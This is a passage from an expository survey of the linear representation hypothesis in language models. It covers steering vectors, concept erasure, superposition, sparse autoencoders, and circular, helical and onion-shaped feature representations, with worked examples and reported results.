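Prompting did far better than the difference in means, even though the researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the difference in means scored about 0.24 in both. Sparse autoencoders, which learn directions without labels, scored 0.165, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) later argued that they can outperform simple baselines.

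Turner and colleagues had reported better results from steering than from prompting, but they tested OPT, a model without instruction training, and their prompt made its text more toxic. The Gemma models were trained to follow instructions, so prompting works better on them.

The probe and the difference in means detected concepts almost equally well, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high on steering. This fits the earlier point that a probe and an offset are different kinds of object.

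### Why success does not identify the model's own direction

Steering shows that later layers respond to the added vector. Turner and colleagues argued that it gives stronger evidence for linear features than probing does, because it shows that the model uses the information. But many different vectors can produce the same response.

Suppose a later layer measures sentiment by taking the dot product of the activation with (1, 0). Adding either (1, 3) or (1, −3) to the activation raises this measurement by 1, although the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions (their cosine is −0.8) and neither points along (1, 0). Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so far more vectors can have the same effect. Similarly, Braun found that in Llama 2, vectors for the same behaviour derived from different types of prompt had cosines as low as 0.07 but performed about equally well on average.

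The added vector may also change behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses by itself. The "weddings" vector consists largely of the activations that the word "weddings" produces. Adding it to a prompt may therefore have much the same effect as inserting the word, even if the model has no general direction for writing about weddings.

Removing information tests more directly whether a model needs it, provided there is a suitable control. *LEACE* erased linear information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relies on something that the erasure removed. An older method for erasing the same information raised the error to 3.24, so much of that method's effect must have come from damage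 to other information. LEACE's method may also cause some of this damage. In the largest Pythia model, it raised the error above that of a baseline that ignores context, which seems too large an effect to come from losing part-of-speech information alone.

The researchers also erased information about parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. The effect was greatest in layer 11, although probes for parts of speech work best in earlier layers. Removing a property therefore does not necessarily have the most effect in the layer where it is easiest to read.

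### How much the hypothesis predicted

The linear representation hypothesis gave researchers reason to expect that adding some vector would change a model's behaviour, and they found such vectors for many behaviours. Even so, Turner and colleagues wrote that they were surprised that activations from separate prompts could combine this way.

Tan and colleagues derived a stricter prediction from the hypothesis, that each basic feature has one direction that works across all inputs. Success on inputs similar to the training examples is only weak evidence for this, because almost any smooth function is roughly linear over a small enough region. The vectors that still worked after the prompt changed support the prediction for some behaviours, but the inputs that moved the wrong way count against it for others. A defender could reply that a dataset about, say, preferring immediate rewards combines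 several features. Tan and colleagues consider this possible, but the reply again defends the hypothesis after a failed test by changing what counts as the feature.

The hypothesis doesn't predict which layer is right for steering, how strong a vector can be before the text deteriorates, how often steering will fail, or what else it will change. Researchers have had to establish these by experiment, separately for each model and behaviour.

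## Storing more features than dimensions

Activations in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another. A language model seems to need to represent far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that models have information about people with a modest public profile, including several of the researchers, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. If every such person, place and topic needs its own direction at right angles to the rest, 4,096 dimensions are too few.

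The proposed solution is superposition. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions are allowed to overlap slightly.

### Interference between overlapping directions

Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). To read the features, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, then applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero.

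| Active features | Activation | Dot products with A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only A is active, the readings are exactly right. If A and B are both active, each halves the other's reading, and if all three are active, they cancel out. Researchers call it interference when one feature changes another's reading.

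The harm from interference depends on how often features are active together. If three features are each active 5% of the time, independently of one another, two or more are active in about 5% of the inputs that contain any of them. If each is active half the time, this rises to 57%. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are rarely active.

More dimensions also reduce interference between features. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016. If 20 features are active at strength 1, their effects on the reading of an unrelated feature partly cancel, so the typical error is only about 0.07.

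### How many features fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how much room superposition provides. If we pick $m$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, making every entry either $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, the probability that any two have a cosine beyond $\pm\mu$ is less than

$$m^2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$$

As long as this is below 1, there must be a set of $m$ directions within the limit. With 4,096 dimensions and a limit of 0.1, the argument guarantees room for about 28,000 directions. Doubling the dimensions squares that number, to about 780 million.

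But small overlaps can add up. If $k$ features are active at once, with strengths of at most 1, a reading can be wrong by up to $k\mu$. To keep every error below $\varepsilon$, we need $\mu=\varepsilon/k$, so the number of dimensions has to grow with $k^2\log m$. By this method, storing a million features with errors below 0.5 takes about 22,000 dimensions if 10 are active at once, and about 88,000 if 20 are. Garg and colleagues proved that no other arrangement can do much better if we have to read the features with linear probes.

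These figures are far above Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions, but they cover the worst case, in which all the interference pushes a reading the same way. A real model can probably tolerate occasional errors.

A nonlinear method could recover the features from far fewer dimensions. The number needed grows with $k\log(m/k)$, rather than with $k^2\log m$ as it does for a linear method. So even if an activation is a sum of feature directions, a linear probe may not be able to read every feature in it. Elhage and colleagues had treated being a sum of feature directions and being linearly readable as going together.

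Garg and colleagues also showed that features can have very similar directions and still be easy to read. For example, if "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (1, 1), the directions are only 45 degrees apart. But the probe (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", while the probe (0, 1) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". This works as long as each probe is nearly at right angles to the directions of the other features.

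The number of features can grow this quickly only if the number active at once stays small. Elhage and colleagues considered the case where each feature is active in a fixed share of inputs, so storing more features means more are active at once. The number of features then grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

### Word senses as a sum

These results concern what a network could store, not whether training makes it do so. Some early evidence that it does came from word vectors. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked how one vector can represent a word with several meanings. They cited word-vector analogies as an inspiration. For "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or an act of fastening, they proposed that

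$$v_{\text{tie}}\approx\alpha_1v_{\text{tie1}}+\alpha_2v_{\text{tie2}}+\alpha_3v_{\text{tie3}}+\dots$$

Each vector on the right is the one training would produce if that sense were a separate word. Each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. If three quarters of all mentions of "tie" were about clothing, the clothing sense would have a weight of 0.75.

To test this, Arora and colleagues created words with two known meanings. They picked random pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with a single made-up word throughout Wikipedia, and trained vectors for the made-up words. With 1,000 pairs, the GloVe vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted weighted sums. When they merged about 90% of the vocabulary this way, the average was still 0.77.

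Working backwards from "tie" to its senses is harder, because infinitely many sums give the same vector. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by making all words share one set of directions and allowing each word to use only a few. This is called sparse coding. It looks for directions $A_j$ and weights $\alpha_{w,j}$ that minimise

$$\sum_w\Big\lVert v_w-\sum_j\alpha_{w,j}A_j\Big\rVert^2$$

while at most five of the weights for each word differ from zero. About 2,000 directions worked best, nearly seven times as many as the vectors' 300 dimensions. For "tie", the method picked directions whose nearest words were about clothes ("trousers", "blouse"), sports leagues, drawn matches ("scoreline", "goalless"), electrical wiring and opera singers. The last one seems to be a mistake, and the method often made mistakes with the last one or two directions.

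In another test, the method had to pick out a word's true senses from a list of 20. About 65% of its choices were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who weren't native English speakers did about as well. When Arora and colleagues repeated the sparse coding from different random starting points, many of the directions were nearly the same. About 100 of the 2,000 directions had no apparent meaning.

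### A small network that learns superposition

Elhage and colleagues wanted to see whether a neural network would learn superposition on its own, so they built one small enough to understand fully. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ invented features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and tries to reconstruct it:

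$$h=Wx\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the directions of the features, and the same directions serve to read them. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2$$

Given five features of differing importance and two dimensions, the network stored more features as they became sparser. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four as two pairs, with the directions in each pair pointing opposite ways. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon.

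A version of the network without ReLU never used superposition. It stored only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse the features were, because any overlap between directions increased its error. ReLU makes negative interference harmless when only one feature is active, as in the example with three features. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions also cause some positive interference, since their cosine is 0.31. The network learns a slightly negative $b$ to cut off small positive readings, and makes the vectors slightly longer to compensate.

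To study importance, the researchers gave the network two features and a single dimension. The network could store only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions, in which case they cancel when both are active. As the researchers varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature, the best solution switched abruptly from one of these to another. Storing both was best only when the features were sparse.

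The arrangements were surprisingly regular when 400 equally important features competed for 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues measured each feature's share of a dimension as

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. For the three directions in the first example, this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3. As sparsity changed, the values clustered around a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a geometric shape.

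| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The network placed separate shapes at right angles to one another, so features in different shapes didn't interfere. Several of the shapes are also solutions to the physics problem of arranging electrons on a sphere so that they repel each other as little as possible.

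The arrangement also depended on which features occurred together. The network tended to put features that were always active together at right angles, or side by side if that was impossible. If there was still too little room, it merged them into one. It tended to put features that were never active together in opposite directions.

### What the toy model predicted about real networks

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less sure that the geometric shapes would. Besides the existence of neurons with mixed meanings, they listed several facts that fitted their model. These neurons often share a layer with neurons that have a clear meaning. They are more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are probably rarer, and very common in the early layers of transformers.

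None of these was an advance prediction, because researchers had already observed them.

Elhage and colleagues had suggested building models without superposition, accepting some loss in performance, so that each neuron would stand for one feature. The Anthropic team behind much of that paper later tried this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that making activations extremely sparse removed superposition, but the neurons still had mixed meanings.

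They gave a simple example to explain why. Suppose a model has a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model's average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it responds to two of the four, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with mixed meanings, even though there is no superposition. Mixed neurons had been the main reason to suspect superposition in real networks, so this result weakens that evidence.

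### Sparse autoencoders

The other suggestion was to leave the model as it is and search for its directions afterwards, as Arora and colleagues had done with word vectors. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did this with a small additional network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation $x$ and computes

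$$c=\text{ReLU}(Mx+b)\qquad\hat x=M^\top c$$

Each row of $M$ is a direction of length 1, and $c$ gives the strength of each direction in the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_i|c_i|$$

The first term favours accurate reconstructions. The second adds up the strengths, so it favours reconstructions that use few directions. A larger $\alpha$ gives sparser but less accurate reconstructions. Training requires no labelled examples, and researchers work out what each direction means afterwards.

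Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual streams of two small language models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). To rate each direction, they had a language model read texts that activated it, write a description, and use the description to predict how strongly other texts would activate it. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. The first five directions in one dictionary scored as follows.

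| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words starting with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

On average, the directions scored well above single neurons, random directions and those found by older statistical methods. But the advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly disappeared by the last one. The scores also depend on how well a language model can write descriptions, so a low score doesn't prove that a direction is meaningless.

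The directions also affected the model's output. One was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made "s" less likely as the next token. In prompts such as "Alice gave a snack to", changing a few of the autoencoder's directions altered the predicted name more effectively than changing the same number of directions from principal component analysis.

Bricken and colleagues tried much larger dictionaries on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 directions on 8 billion activations, studied one with 4,096 in detail, and argued that its typical direction had a clear meaning. They avoided more powerful methods of sparse coding because these might recover information that the model couldn't access. They found no satisfactory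 single measure of whether an autoencoder was working. They also left open whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest autoencoder had 34 million directions for the middle layer. According to the abstract, the features worked across languages and also responded to images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge.

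### Splitting and absorption

The directions an autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary. A broad feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A related problem is absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that have their own specific feature.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give an example from Google's gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns a text into a single vector. They found the feature that best detected the initial letter "a" and recorded how often it was active for different beginnings.

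| Size of autoencoder | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |

The larger autoencoder had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and their directions included part of the direction for "a". Someone using its general "a" feature to find words that start with "a" would therefore miss most words that start with those pairs.

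Requiring sparsity can cause this even if the model has a direction for "a". Suppose a word activates both "a" and "ap" at strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. Using both directions adds 2 to the sum of strengths in the autoencoder's loss. A single direction halfway between them can give the same reconstruction at a strength of √2, about 1.41. Peng and colleagues limited the number of active features instead of penalising their total strength, but merging two features reduces that number too. In their tests, the general feature for "a" recovered in the largest autoencoders, which they allowed more active features. When they allowed the smaller ones the same number, the dip disappeared.

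Autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values also learn partly different features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* explains that many combinations of directions and strengths give the same reconstruction, and that sparsity reduces this ambiguity but doesn't generally remove it.

### When the tool fails

A reconstruction also leaves out a residue, $x-\hat x$, which may contain information that the model needs. When Cunningham and colleagues used a larger $\alpha$, they could not change the model's predictions as fully, even by editing many features.

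The residue might contain structure that isn't a sum of directions, which would be a problem for the strong form of the hypothesis. But it might also contain ordinary features that are too rare for the autoencoder to include in its dictionary. Splitting, absorption and dependence on random starting values are equally ambiguous. They show that if a model has a fixed set of features, an autoencoder can miss them, but they don't show that the model has no such set.

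An autoencoder's success is also ambiguous evidence for the hypothesis, because an autoencoder can only describe activations as sums of directions, whatever the model does. If a model arranged the days of the week in a circle, for example, an autoencoder could assign each day its own direction and reconstruct all seven without revealing the circle. Lee and colleagues list *Scaling Monosemanticity* both among the studies that support the hypothesis and among those that assume it.

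In the 2025 AxBench comparison with simpler methods, sparse autoencoders steered models better than linear probes but worse than the difference in means. The full title of *Position* (2025) urges researchers to use autoencoders to "discover unknowns". It is reasonable to use autoencoders for this and probes for known concepts, since a probe can find only a concept that someone has already thought of and labelled. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes autoencoders as a scalable way to break activations down into interpretable features.

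There may also be too many features to list. A plain sum of features would need a separate feature for every word in every grammatical role to record which word plays which role in a sentence, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* calls this number "hopelessly large". Superposition lets a model store more features than it has dimensions, but it doesn't explain how the model would learn so many related features separately.

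### Do larger autoencoders agree?

Smith proposed testing the strong form of the hypothesis by checking whether large enough autoencoders settle on one set of features. Peng and colleagues turned a similar idea into a theory. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed set, and that each combination of features occurs with many different strengths. They prove that any smaller set of directions that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs. Their example is a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The person can then describe the pair with one word instead of two, but describing a tree on its own takes both "sidewalktree" and another word for the missing sidewalk.

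They also prove that a dictionary too small for all the features will still recover the most common ones, if its sparsity is set correctly. If the features are ranked by frequency and the dictionary has k entries, it is guaranteed to recover any feature that is sufficiently more common than all the features ranked after the kth combined.

This led to three predictions, which they tested on Google's model and another embedding model, llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with autoencoders of up to 131,072 directions.

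| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many features in a small autoencoder reappear in all larger ones | 73% and 69% of the directions in autoencoders of size 4,096 did so |
| Autoencoders trained on different texts share many features | They shared 26–59% of directions; principal component analysis shared at most 15% |
| Large autoencoders find both general and specific features | Detection at every level was best in the two largest sizes |

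The largest autoencoder for Google's model had 114,762 pairs of general and specific features, including pairs that form a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns.

The second and third predictions contradicted the common view that features depend on the training data and only become narrower as dictionaries grow. The results are the best evidence so far that autoencoders of different sizes find some of the same features. But the predictions specified only "many", not a number, so it isn't clear what result would have refuted them. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, an angle of up to about 45 degrees. That is far closer than chance would produce in thousands of dimensions, but matched directions can still differ considerably. Both models produce one vector for a whole text, and features in the middle layers of a language model that generates text may be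 less stable.

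## Features that lie on circles and curves

A sparse autoencoder can split a circle of weekdays across several directions. To recover such circles, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped autoencoder directions that pointed in similar ways, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months of the year, and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. The researchers also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, an open model.

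A circle takes up two dimensions. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and each following day is a seventh of a turn further round. Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so both have the same first coordinate. Another direction might give all seven days different values, but it would put days from opposite sides of the circle next to each other. A rotation by about 51 degrees moves every day to the next, much like the rotations that Paccanaro and Hinton's system learned for adding digits. No fixed offset does this, because the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87).

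Two ordinary features that often occur together could also fill a plane. Engels and colleagues therefore counted a two-dimensional feature as irreducible only if no rotation of the axes splits it into two statistically independent features, or into two that never occur together. The circle passes this test because a day's first coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the second. In practice, they measured how close each group came to splitting. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Most of the other high-ranking groups had no obvious meaning, and the researchers didn't know why.

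### Testing whether models use the circle

Engels and colleagues asked three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Days correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 did about as well as guessing, even though it has both circles. A model can therefore have a circular representation without being able to calculate with it.

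For the other two models, the researchers fitted a probe that read a day's position on the circle from its activation. They then replaced that position with the ideal point for a different day and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as swapping in the whole activation from a question about the other day. When they moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. These interventions are good evidence that the models use the position on the circle to identify the day, but they don't show how the models do the addition.

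### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more elaborate shape for the numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, they modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a matrix $C$ multiplied by a list of nine values:

$$h_a=C\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\Big]$$

The first value places the numbers along a line. Each cosine and sine pair places them on a circle that repeats every $T$ numbers, so the circle with $T=10$ gives the last digit and the one with $T=2$ separates odd from even. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also use the word for the line combined with all the circles.

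To test it, they gave the model a sum with one number changed, then replaced the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the original activation. The table shows how much this raised the original answer's score at the best layer. For comparison, they also tried inserting the whole original activation and, separately, a version reduced to its main principal components.

| Task | Whole activation | Principal components | Helix |
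|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix did better than the principal components on addition and subtraction but worse on the other three tasks shown, so it probably isn't the whole representation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect, so the formula probably isn't so flexible that it would fit any data.

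Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds by combining angles, like the hands of a clock. On the circle with $T=10$, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180 degrees. Together they make 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of 2. This is the last digit of 12. Adding the two vectors wouldn't give this result, because the coordinates of the combined angle depend on products:

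$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

### Six months after August

Months also lie on a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about them by adding numbers rather than by turning that circle. To find the month six months after August, it first works out 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February.

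The researchers located the addition in layer 18, where the model already has information about the answer, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer month until layers 22 to 25. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Activations from a question about months could also make the model complete an ordinary sum with "14". When the model gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, this method showed that it had still computed the right sum in 63% of cases.

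These results are compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the activation at the name of the day or month. The model can use the circle to identify the month in the question without using that circle to do the addition. It still adds using circles, but these repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers rather than every 12, and the model also uses them for days, hours and plain numbers.

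In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B only to move its internal number circles closer to ideal ones, without correcting its answers. Its accuracy on month questions, some with offsets of several years, rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% after ordinary training on the correct answers. But when the researchers copied just the improved circles into the original model, accuracy reached only 37.3%. The training had evidently improved something else too, so the gain doesn't prove that blurred circles caused the original errors.

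### A line that turned out to be a curve

Circles suit cyclic concepts, but a model can also represent a plain count along a curve rather than a straight line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires the model to track how many characters it has read since the last break.

When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation required six dimensions. A linear regression on the activations still predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), which by the usual standards of probing would be enough to conclude that the count is represented linearly. A curve can move steadily in one direction while also winding through others, and a linear probe detects only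 the steady part.

Bending the curve through six dimensions keeps nearby counts similar and separates more distant ones. If the 150 counts lay along a short straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. To find the end of a line of text, some of the model's attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width. The dot product between the two is then large when only a certain number of characters remain.

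Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the curve. In a text where the current line had reached 42 characters, they replaced the model's position on the curve with the average position for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions altered whether the model broke the line.

An autoencoder represented the same curve with ten features for the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55, with about two active at a time. The curve and the ten features reconstruct nearly the same activations, so describing the model as having one curved feature or ten straight ones is partly a matter of choice.

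### Positions stored by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) reported a shape that is harder to reconcile with the linear representation hypothesis than any of these. They trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random tokens, from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. Between reading and repeating, the network has to hold the whole sequence in a single vector.

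They first hypothesised that each position had its own set of dimensions, and tested this by replacing the contents of those dimensions to change one token in the output. They then tested the same idea for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Both hypotheses failed for the smallest networks, even though those networks repeated at least 95% of the sequences correctly. The researchers noticed that these networks let in less and less of each new token, and suspected that the size of a token's vector recorded its position.

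A small example shows how this can work. Let token A be (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1), and let the network multiply the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence B, A, A becomes

$$(0,1)+0.1\,(1,0)+0.01\,(1,0)=(0.11,\,1)$$

The largest part is B, so the network outputs B and subtracts (0, 1), leaving (0.11, 0). The largest part is now A, and subtracting (0.1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0), which is the second A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

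To test the idea, the researchers learned a vector for every token and a scale for every position, then used both to swap one token for another. The table gives the share of swaps that worked.

| Network size | Dimensions for each position | Dimensions for each pair | Scale for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
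| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

When they changed the scale by the same amount at each position instead of learning how it changes, accuracy for the network of size 64 fell to 21%. The scaling method also worked on large networks that give each position its own dimensions, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation. The case for onions in the small networks also depends on the failure of the linear methods.

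In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered codes that pack several values into one dimension, and expected networks to use them rarely. Csordás and colleagues found such a code where dimensions were scarcest. Keeping every combination of token and position separate would take roughly 300 directions, but 64 dimensions allow only 64 without overlap. They point out that large language models also have too few dimensions for all their features, but they did not look for onions in those models. The code also suits only sequences that a network recalls in order, because the network must remove the first four tokens to reach the fifth.

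### Olah's revised definition

An early version of the paper on circles set off a discussion about what "linear" should mean. Chris Olah answered in a July 2024 note, part of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah conceded that the 2022 definition had mixed up two claims, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah thought the second mattered much more and restated the hypothesis in terms of two properties:

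- **Composition as addition.** The model represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling.** Making a feature stronger or weaker multiplies its vector by a number and leaves its meaning unchanged.

A feature can then occupy several dimensions. Each day on the circle has its own ray from the centre, and a point further along the ray represents the same day more strongly. A single direction is still enough to detect or add "Tuesday". Engels and colleagues accepted this reading. They had found that a third dimension represented intensity and set the radius of the circle, so the full shape was closer to a cone, as the scaling rule requires.

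The curve of character counts fits in the same way, since Gurnee and colleagues treat the angle as the count and the length as the model's confidence. The helix can also fit, as long as no two numbers lie on the same ray. However, the experiments tested only where numbers lie, not what happens when their vectors get longer or shorter.

The onion representation is not linear in this sense. Its vectors add up, but multiplying the vector for B by 0.1 moves B from the first position to the second instead of making it weaker. Olah had written that if representations turned out not to be linear in this way, it would be "back to the drawing board" for much of the field. Csordás and colleagues published their counterexample the following month, but it came from networks much smaller and simpler than the ones Olah's team studies.

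Olah's reply weakens the hypothesis. It gives up the claim that each concept has one direction, which most people take from the king and queen example. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because any seven points fit into six dimensions, whatever pattern they form. In a comment on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith said it was a "common move" to rescue the hypothesis with a vaguer definition of "feature". But Olah's definition is clearer than the old one, and it still rules out some representations, such as the onion.

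Lee and colleagues count circles, spirals and onions against the strong form, but only the onions clearly remain counterexamples under Olah's definition. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* treats a line and a plane as different kinds of object, both compatible with linearity, so researchers have to specify the number of dimensions before they can test a claim.

### What lies between Tuesday and Wednesday

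The directions for the seven days of the week could happen to lie on a circle without forming a single feature. Olah suggested looking at the points between them. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had such a result from Mistral 7B, which placed "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

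Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with controls. Times of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as times of day did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour in a sentence like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

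Sentences expressing uncertainty between two days mostly moved the activation inwards along one day's ray rather than into the gap between the two. This fits the rule that length represents intensity. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a ring. Days are discrete, so the same may not hold for colours or character counts.

Gupta and colleagues credit Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) with putting the broader idea into mathematical form. In that account, a representation manifold is a shape in activation space whose geometry mirrors the structure of the concept, so that nearby points stand for similar values. Modell and colleagues also reported that the hues of the colour wheel form a circle. As the gaps between weekdays show, researchers who draw a smooth curve through a few points can't assume that the rest of the curve has a meaning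 in the model.

### Deriving a circle from word counts

Text alone can produce the ring. Karkada and colleagues start from the observation that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. For example, "March" and "April" occur together about as much as "September" and "October". They call this translation symmetry because shifting both months by the same amount barely changes this frequency.

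The four seasons form a cycle small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the table that word2vec approximately factorises has an entry of 1.2 for a season paired with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones (the numbers are invented).

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
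| Winter | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

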